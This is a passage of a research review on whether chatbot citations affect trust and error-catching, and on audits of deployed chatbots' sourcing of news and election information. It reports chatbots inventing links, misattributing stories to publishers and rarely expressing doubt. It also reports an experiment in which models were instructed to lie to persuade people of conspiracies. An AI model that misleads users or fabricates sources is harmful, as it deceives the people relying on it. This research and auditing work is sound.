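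It is also unclear whether random citations raise trust more than no citations. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random. The implied advantage over uncited answers is about 0.13 points in the regression and about 0.26 in the simple averages. The paper's only direct test compared uncited answers with the random-citation answers that people had checked, and found no significant difference. The evidence is also weaker than the thousands of ratings suggest, because each participant supplied ten of them.

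The findings of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do, because in both, people mostly rated answers without seeing what was wrong with the citations. Neither experiment provides good evidence about how people react once they have seen the problem.

### How often people check

Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which is a generous measure. Participants checked 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8 per cent), and 42 per cent of participants checked at least once during the session. That share was 58 per cent among those who saw five citations per answer and 25 per cent among those who saw one, but the five-citation group trusted the answers hardly any more. Some of the extra checks may have been accidental, because more citations give people more chances to move the mouse over one unintentionally.

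In the survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time. Of 1,000 people, 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. This fits what Ding observed, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully claim to check sometimes. For the same reason, asking people whether they verify answers is a poor way to measure how many answers go unverified.

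In one experiment, Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. In another, He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with the help of a chatbot that cited web pages. These participants had to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason than most users to look at the sources.

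| Study | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking on it | About 22% and 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine chatbots |
| He and Liu | Opening sources to read them | 1.2 to 4.5 times per essay, with about 26 citations shown |
| Li and Aral | Extra clicks when an answer had links | 0.33 per answer |
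| Warren and colleagues | Survey answers about verification | About 95% sometimes, 1.4% always |

These rates are not directly comparable. Moving the mouse over a number takes less effort than reading a page and can happen by accident. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating buttons, so they could only estimate how many more clicks people made when links were present. They also found that people with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer. Most of that extra time went into the first three answers, so interest in the links faded within minutes. Ding and colleagues found no such decline over ten questions.

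He and Liu compared four ways for a chatbot to display the same sources. The display affected how much people read the sources, but ratings of trust, transparency and confidence did not differ significantly. When the list of sources was behind a button, participants opened sources 4.5 times on average and read them for 69 seconds in total. When details popped up under the mouse, they opened sources 1.2 times and read for 23 seconds. The pop-ups included a short extract, which may have satisfied some people's curiosity. Participants who saw the pop-ups still cited 5.4 sources on average in their essays, so they must have cited many pages they had never opened.

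In He and Liu's experiment, trust ratings stayed level while reading time tripled, which shows that ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do. The experiment can't show whether citations raise trust, because it had no group without citations.

The effort of checking is an obvious reason for the low rates. One interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study liked having sources but would probably not open them when in a rush, because checking meant "extra work". Several interviewees wanted the chatbot to show the relevant extract beside the statement it supported, which would make checking easier.

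### Why checkers trust answers less

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. The study did not assign people to check or not to check, so the people and answers in the two groups may have differed from the start. The finding therefore doesn't establish that checking citations lowers trust.

The simplest explanation for lower trust in checked answers is that people are more likely to check answers they already doubt. Suppose people read 100 cited answers. They doubt 20 of them and rate their trust in those at 6, and they rate the other 80 at 8. They then check five of the doubtful answers and five of the others, and what they find never changes a rating. The ten checked answers average 7, and the 90 unchecked ones average about 7.7. Checking appears to lower trust by about 0.7 points, even though it had no effect.

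Ding and colleagues expected this pattern because they start from the idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. Their results fit that idea, but also several others. A difficult question could lead to a vague answer, which earns less trust, and also make people want to look further. Some people may also be sceptical by temperament, and so give low ratings and check often. In the experiment, men, liberals and people in cities checked more.

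The ratings before and after a check are more informative. If opening a citation damaged trust in the chatbot, ratings should have dropped on the next few questions, especially for people who had just seen an irrelevant web address. Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in either group, but they had few checks to analyse and could have missed a modest one.

Li and Aral found partly the opposite. Participants who gave an answer a higher trust score clicked slightly more on its page but spent slightly less time there. Both relationships are extremely weak and leave the same uncertainty about cause and effect. The randomized comparison in their experiment is better evidence, and in it adding links increased clicking, time on the page and trust.

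An experiment could test whether opening citations affects trust by requiring a random half of the participants to open them before rating the answer. Trust should rise when the cited page supports the answer and fall when the page contradicts it, so an average over both kinds of page would reveal little.

### Useful signal or decoration?

If the chance that someone will follow the links keeps citations accurate, they are a useful signal even to people who never open them. Suppose chatbots' cited answers are right 84 per cent of the time and their uncited answers 80 per cent. A user who trusts cited answers slightly more is then responding to a real difference. In that case, the small effects that Li and Aral measured would be roughly appropriate, and much larger ones would be worrying.

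The same habit becomes a weakness when a company can add links without improving the answers. Li and Aral's experiment reproduces this situation. Both groups read the same text, so the extra trust cannot have reflected better answers. On this view, a citation signals authority, as a white coat does in an advertisement. The number of citations hardly matters, a bad link doesn't make people trust the answer less, and few people check the links. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In Ding's experiment, that impression would have been false for every answer, because the website added the citations afterwards.

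Both views are consistent with trust staying the same when the evidence has a hidden fault. A person who relies on citations as a signal doesn't open each one, just as someone who trusts a restaurant's hygiene certificate doesn't inspect the kitchen. A better test is whether trust changes when people can see the quality of the evidence, and two smaller experiments from 2026 suggest that it can.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of chatbot answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with an explanation of each answer's sources or coverage. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 after reading the explanations. In the comparisons about sources, the better answer came with supporting passages, while the weaker one came with a notice that it had "no traceable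 origin".

That notice gave readers a far stronger hint than a missing link would, and commercial chatbots do not normally attach one to their own answers. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone first judged each pair without explanations, so some might have changed their minds on a second reading even if no explanations had been added. Every explanation was truthful, so the experiment didn't test how people would react to a convincing passage attached to a wrong answer.

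Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested citations that show how a chatbot calculated a number. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3 per cent of an online shop's users abandon their purchases between the shopping cart and the checkout. When a reader moves the mouse over the figure, a panel shows that it covers only people in South Africa on mobile devices. Of these, 67.3 per cent put something in the cart and 36 per cent went on to the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

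The researchers ran two experiments with 90 participants each. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained deliberate errors, and people rated the incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either program code or no explanation. The first result alone could mean that citations only made answers look good, but in that case they would have raised the ratings of incorrect claims too.

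Citations behaved like a signal when they showed readers the evidence or plainly stated that there was none, and more like decoration when they were links or bracketed numbers whose content readers had to look up. The experiments used different tasks and very different sample sizes, so the display may not be the only reason for this difference. A fairer test would give everyone the same answers and the same mix of good and bad sources, vary only whether the supporting passage is visible, and record whether people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

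## Experiments on whether evidence helps people catch errors

Some experiments go beyond trust ratings by mixing right and wrong answers and recording which ones people follow. In one, people followed fewer wrong answers when links were present, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. In another, people read the evidence far more often because it was on the same page as the verdict. But everyone in that experiment had the evidence, so the results cannot show how many errors it helped them catch.

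### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

The first experiments with language models raised doubts about written explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared how well language models and search engines helped 80 crowdworkers check claims. The models checked each claim and explained the result, but people relied on them too heavily when the explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

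In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines along with a language model's fact-checks. The model correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment, which is people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did improve it.

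A tool that catches nearly all false headlines can still be of little use, because people also have to judge the true ones. Suppose people believe 60 per cent of true headlines and 30 per cent of false ones. If a tool makes them more sceptical of all headlines and both figures drop by 20 points, they believe less misinformation but are no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Some participants could choose whether to see the AI's fact-checks. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines, but no more likely to believe true ones. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, since people who asked for a fact-check may already have been more inclined to believe the headline.

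Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they may also argue better for a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several leading models, both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially. People whose model argued for the conspiracy found the model more informative than the other group did, and they reported more trust in AI.

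The truth had some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Because the researchers had told the models to mislead people, the experiments don't show how often models mislead people by mistake. But they make it unlikely that better models alone will solve the problem that Si and colleagues found.

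### Links under right and wrong answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources counteract this effect. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of these the participant ended up agreeing with it. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first, but then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

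The main experiment had 308 American participants. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right about four and wrong about four. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

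| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' own answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. But even with links, people got only slightly more than half of the questions right, when random guessing would have got about half.

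Kim and colleagues deliberately used hard questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often sounded more plausible than the right one, so the percentages probably overstate how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links helped some participants reject the error. But the links also raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68 per cent of those answers were wrong.

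Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who left the links closed and 19.5 per cent for those who had no links. Since participants chose when to click, the 13-point gap between the first two groups does not reliably measure the effect of reading a source.

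People also did better with unopened links than with none, which is puzzling. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues suggest that the linked sites' good reputation may explain much of the benefit. But a link to a respected site under a wrong answer should make people more likely to accept it. Another possibility is that people opened links mostly for answers they would otherwise have accepted. The unopened group would then contain a larger share of answers they already doubted, which would raise its score even if unopened links had no effect.

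The experiment was a favourable test for links because the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta was wrong. Anyone who read them carefully could discover the error. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. If the pages had repeated the error, as copies of the windmill meme do, reading them would have confirmed the wrong answer.

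Three of the chatbot's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so people could find the mistake without looking beyond the answer. The one about Brazil said yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, roughly half. Participants followed 69.7 per cent of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3 per cent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

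### Evidence on the same page

In the experiment that included the windmill claim, Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. Each of their 208 participants saw eight claims, along with the model's verdict on each claim, its certainty score and two boxes that opened to reveal the extracts. Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims. They had five minutes per claim to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research". The model was right about four claims and wrong about four.

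The researchers switched to the choice between the two buttons late. In an early trial, they had asked people whether each claim was true or false, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. That is a sensible way to check a claim, but the researchers could learn little from it about when people rely on a system.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first gave reasons for the verdict. The second gave reasons for the model's uncertainty and was meant to reduce overreliance. The third only restated the verdict and the score.

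| Explanation | Correct verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Participants who opened both extracts for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Verdict and score only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| All participants | 73% | 36% | 64% |

People read far more of the evidence in this experiment than in the one by Kim and colleagues, where participants opened links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. Only three people here opened no evidence. The extracts were short and appeared beside the verdict, so reading them took little effort. The role of fact-checker may also have encouraged people to look at them.

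The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the model, but those without a real explanation opened more of the evidence. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without changing the decisions.

Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause overreliance when people also have the evidence, but the result is too uncertain to show whether they are right. People who saw reasons for the verdict followed wrong verdicts 4 percentage points more often than those who saw only the verdict and score. Explanations without links had a similar effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding 4.6 points. With about 70 people in each group, the newer experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size.

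#### What the 36 per cent means

People followed 73 per cent of correct verdicts and 36 per cent of wrong ones, so they clearly distinguished between the two. The experiment cannot show how much the evidence contributed to this, because every participant could open the extracts. A group shown only the verdict and score would have provided the missing comparison.

Some wrong verdicts were also easy to doubt from the explanation alone. For example, the model judged it true that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who did not wear a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament. Its explanation quoted a passage that placed Ronaldo "among many other captains who wore normal armbands", which shows the claim is false.

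Participants who chose "do more research" when the verdict was wrong may have found the error or may just have felt unsure. Someone who chose it every time would have shown no overreliance, even without reading anything. Participants who wanted more research could give "The AI is incorrect" as their reason, but the paper does not report how many did. In the experiment with Theta, people had to answer yes or no, so the much higher rates of overreliance there are not evidence that links work less well than extracts.

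A further comparison has the same weakness, because it does not separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the published version of the experiment, Sun (2026) reports that people followed the model in 50 per cent of the cases where they said they had used the evidence and in 64 per cent of the others. Suppose that in the other cases people followed 78 per cent of correct verdicts and 50 per cent of wrong ones, which averages 64. The fall to 50 could mean that people who used the evidence still followed 78 per cent of correct verdicts but only 22 per cent of wrong ones. It could equally mean that they followed half of each and had become worse at telling them apart.

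The certainty score influenced people, who followed 63 per cent of the verdicts with high scores and 47 per cent of those with low scores. It could not help them spot errors, because Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that half of the verdicts in each group were wrong.

#### Passages without publishers

The researchers removed the publishers' names so that participants' opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results, and told everyone to assume the evidence was reasonably reliable. The experiment therefore tested how people use passages without testing how they judge publishers.

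Some participants wrote that they found it hard to trust the evidence fully without the sources' names, and some tried to guess the source from the format, the language or the presence of statistics. One person usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the page showed that the sources were respectable. Numbers don't show whether a source is reliable. The figure of 11.6 billion microplastics per tea bag, for example, comes from one of the tea sellers.

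In all four cases where the model was wrong, the extracts contained a sentence that contradicted its verdict, so participants had to notice that the model had misread usable evidence. Links let people do the same in the experiment with Theta. Neither experiment included a wrong answer that accurately reflected a bad source, the kind of error for which people most need to know where the evidence came from.

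### Less trust but no more editing

More detailed provenance could help people find errors, but it also gives them more to read. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that divides a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in research papers. The tool marks unsupported claims in the answer and lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer.

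Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on missions to Mars. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. While editing, participants could ask a chatbot about the papers. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler display that showed the source passage for a highlighted sentence.

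Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than after using the simpler display (4.22). But they did not edit the draft significantly more, and they were about equally confident in the result. People who trusted the model more tended to edit less with the simpler display, but trust and editing were almost unrelated with PaperTrail.

To measure reliance, the researchers left out common words such as "the", then counted the words a participant had added, deleted or replaced. They divided this count by the number of words in the longer of the two versions and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler display.

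This score can be misleading as a measure of whether people caught errors. If someone corrects the one wrong number in a 200-word draft, the score is 0.995, which looks like almost total reliance. If they instead replace 50 words to improve the style and leave the wrong number in place, the score is 0.75. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose the score to measure whether people edited, not whether the edits were good, so the experiment cannot show whether PaperTrail improved the drafts.

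The PaperTrail study also cannot show whether the drop in trust was justified, because it did not compare trust in accurate and inaccurate answers. Almost any short answer leaves out something relevant, and PaperTrail displays each omission on a red card, so even a good answer could look suspicious.

Practical problems may have kept people from acting on their doubts. The system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and the researchers had suggested finishing each task in about 20 minutes. Over half the participants mentioned lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated PaperTrail as harder to use than the simpler display. The researchers had already excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because slow responses had kept them from using the information.

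Both displays gave access to source passages, so the experiment compared a detailed form of provenance with a simpler one. It is evidence that adding detail may not change what busy experts do, but it does not show that passages are useless.

### What source information does on its own

A record of origin can sometimes expose a deception directly. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested records based on the C2PA standard for images and videos. In the United States and Britain, 595 people rated posts in an imitation social media feed, then rated them again with information about who had made or edited the media and when.

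Provenance information often lowered trust in deceptive posts and moved people's judgements closer to the truth. The effect was clearest for composites, which combine several images or videos into one, plausibly because a record that lists the separate parts reveals how the deception worked. Other deceptive posts had misleading captions, which an editing history alone cannot expose, although a date or place might. For media that were not composites, trust and belief rose in some cases and fell in others.

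The records also made people doubt some honest posts. When Feng and colleagues showed participants some media with an incomplete or invalid record, they trusted the media less and thought the accompanying claims were less accurate. But an honest post can have an incomplete record, for instance because not every program supports the standard. Participants seemed to treat a fault in the record as a fault in the content. Changing the wording and design of the labels made no significant difference.

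It is less clear whether a publisher's name helps people detect errors. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and others in which people's experience with photo editing significantly affected how credible they found fake images, but the trustworthiness of the source did not. That result may not apply to text, where readers have fewer visible clues and may depend more on the source.

In Warren and colleagues' interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, chatbot users said they judged credibility partly by the type of source, such as a news organisation, a government website or a research paper, and by its reputation and their own experience with it. One wanted each answer to draw on "three different places, three different sources". This is a reasonable precaution, but a reader can't tell from three publishers' names whether two of them copied the third.

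### Name, link, passage or explanation?

Of these four elements, links have the best experimental support, because Kim and colleagues randomly varied whether links appeared while keeping the answers the same. Links helped modestly, while explanations in the same experiment increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Passages have a strong practical advantage because people read them much more often than links, but their effect on errors is still unmeasured.

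Getting more people to open links would probably not be enough, because in the experiment with Theta, people who opened a link were still wrong 63 per cent of the time when the chatbot was wrong. A short passage containing the relevant sentence may work better than a whole web page, because people don't have to find the sentence themselves. To test this, researchers could give one group the link and another the passage from the same page, and have both groups answer yes or no.

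A familiar publisher's name could also lead people to skip the passage, or an unfamiliar one could make them read it more carefully. None of these experiments varied both the publisher and whether the passage supported the answer.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) comes closest to such a design. In the study, 505 people judged news comments with and without logical fallacies. Different groups saw the same comments labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both, and one group saw no label. According to the paper's subtitle, source cues biased people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements. Because the comments stayed the same, this design can separate the effect of a label from that of the text. But the labels did not name publishers, and participants judged arguments instead of comparing an answer with its source.

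A similar experiment on fact-checking would need two kinds of difficult case. In the first, a passage from a respected publisher fails to support a false answer, so people who rely on the publisher's name will accept an error that a careful reader could catch. In the second, a passage from an unreliable publisher fully supports a false answer. Careful reading makes that answer seem correct, so only people who look into the source have a reason to doubt it.

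## How deployed systems cite and use sources

Companies decide what their deployed chatbots cite, whereas researchers make that choice when they build fictional chatbots for experiments. Companies also change their systems often. To audit these products from outside, researchers put the same questions to several of them and score the answers and links. In 2025, two large audits found many wrong attributions and broken links. Results in 2026 are more mixed. In one test, chatbots debunked most foreign propaganda, but in another they often cited partisan websites posing as local newspapers. Reported rates of bad answers about US elections range from 6 to 90 per cent.

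### Two baselines from 2025

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt, as described in *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took one excerpt from each of 200 articles (ten from each of 20 publishers) and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

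The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37 per cent of the time and Grok 3 was wrong 94 per cent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Grok 3 supplied 154 links that led to error pages, in many cases after it had identified the article correctly. Some of its wrong answers therefore seem to be correct identifications with invented links.

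Some tools cited republished copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, yet the paid version of its product cited syndicated copies of the newspaper's articles in three out of ten cases. Readers lose little if the copy is exact, but the citation names the republisher instead of the newsroom that did the reporting, and anyone who counts each publisher as a separate source may count the same article twice.

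The Tow Center ran each query once, and its queries asked the tools to identify an article's headline from an excerpt, which few people do. The test measured how well the tools identify a source, which is only one part of using it.

The second baseline covers ordinary questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions in 14 languages, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinion added by the assistant. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

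| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent overall, but Gemini accounted for more than half of those cases. The other three assistants averaged 18 per cent. The category is also broad, covering answers with no sources, answers whose sources do not support them, and unverifiable claims about sources.

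Gemini's answer to "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?" had several of these faults. It quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were serious, and the link beside the quotation led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. For another claim, it named a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article that most readers could not have read.

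The questions may have contributed to such faults, because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. That could lead an assistant to credit Radio France with something it had found elsewhere. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's results fell from 51 to 37 per cent. In October 2025 the EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would make it easier to tell a lasting improvement from a temporary one.

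### Chatbots and new falsehoods in 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with the search engines they may replace. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

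NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it rejected the false story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did none of these as a complete failure, and one that did only some of them as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and every chatbot rejected the premise of the monastery question.

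To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. This rule favors search engines, because a page with one good link and nine bad ones passes even though the user still has to pick the good one. The search engines still failed more often than the chatbots.

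The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's mostly did not. People may therefore get a worse answer from a company's search engine than from its chatbot. Google replied that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, so avoiding bad sources does not explain why the chatbots did better. Some chatbots also commented on the reliability of sources, which a list of links does not do. When asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition for the president's resignation, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts instead of audited data.

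Full Fact reported worse results in the same month as NPR. Since February 2026, its reporters had asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model said an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real.

The figure of 39 counts entries in a list, and some entries cover the same mistake by three or four models. It is not an error rate, because Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked. Thirty-three entries date from before publication and six from afterwards. Twenty-seven of the earlier entries concern pictures or videos, so the trial is mainly evidence about how chatbots handle images.

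OpenAI objected that the reporters had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. This objection is serious because most of the errors involved images, although many users would also paste in a link. Both OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the consumer products. Google added that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had published its articles, so it cannot show how the website would have answered before then.

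In a separate project, Full Fact asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Reviewers score each answer for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes being balanced and not amplifying misinformation. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions.

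Some chatbots presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A working link to an official page would not reveal these mistakes. For example, a Welsh government page about free prescriptions is reliable and supports the statement that prescriptions are free, but a patient in England usually has to pay. Readers need to know a source's date and which places it covers.

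### Who is behind the cited pages

An answer can be accurate and still cite a publisher that hides who it is. NewsGuard tested chatbots for this using "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. Its analysts described the audit in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. The analysts chose 12 such sites, six on each side of American politics, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. The chatbots gave 168 answers in total.

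The chatbots cited a pink slime site in 48.2 per cent of the answers, and only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 70.8 per cent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 per cent. These percentages are less precise than they look because each chatbot answered only 24 questions. ChatGPT's figure represents 17 answers and Grok's seven, and the gap between Gemini (41.7 per cent) and Meta AI (37.5 per cent) is one answer.

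The audit's questions were deliberately limited to subjects that the 12 sites had covered, so it does not show how often chatbots cite such sites in general. It also does not show whether the answers that cited them were wrong. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, but they also published far more. The most useful finding is that 80 of the 81 answers that cited a pink slime site did not identify it as one. The publisher background checks that Schlichtkrull proposed are meant to supply this information.

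A chatbot can also attribute a story to a publisher that had nothing to do with it. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated its branding, and Meta AI accepted the false attribution. Its answer said that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, after it had linked the false story to a respected magazine.

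Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 65,000 answers from a website where people compare AI search tools side by side, and found that 9 per cent of the more than 366,000 citations went to news sources. Audits by journalists concentrate on news citations, so their results may be a poor guide to the other 91 per cent. The British consumer organisation Which? examined AI advice on everyday questions and repeatedly found vague or non-existent sources, as well as dubious ones such as old forum threads.

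### Six failure rates for one subject

Several groups audited what chatbots told Americans about elections before the midterms of November 2026. Their results seem to contradict each other because the groups defined failure differently.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Square Group | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Dewey Square Group | Any outdated or inaccurate answer about how to vote | 13.9% |
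| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NewsGuard | Citing a pink slime site | 48.2% |
| States United | Not pointing to the state's official election website | More than 50% |
| Forum AI | Any failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and search tools on real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report, accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

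Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, collected 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Its *Introducing NewsBench* explains that it counted partisan slant and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets as failures, alongside factual errors. By that standard, 90 per cent of the election answers failed, but Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 36 per cent contained factual errors. More than half of the election answers therefore had no factual error but failed on bias or sources, so quoting 90 per cent as the share of wrong answers misreads the figure.

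The States United Democracy Center (2026), a nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from late 2025 and early 2026. It regards a state's official election website as the best source, and the chatbots pointed to that site less than half the time. An answer that gave the right deadline but took it from a newspaper would still fall short of this standard. The standard is reasonable for election rules, because the official site is the primary source and the newspaper may be out of date, but no such site exists for questions such as whether a candidate told the truth.

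Because of how answers are scored, an audit can also report that chatbots are getting worse when another reasonable measure shows them improving. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the rate at which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news rose from 18 to 35 per cent in a year. Over the same period, according to The Decoder, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. The remaining answers debunked the false claims, so the debunking rate rose from 51 to 65 per cent.

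| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Failures, if declining counts as failing | 49% | 35% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

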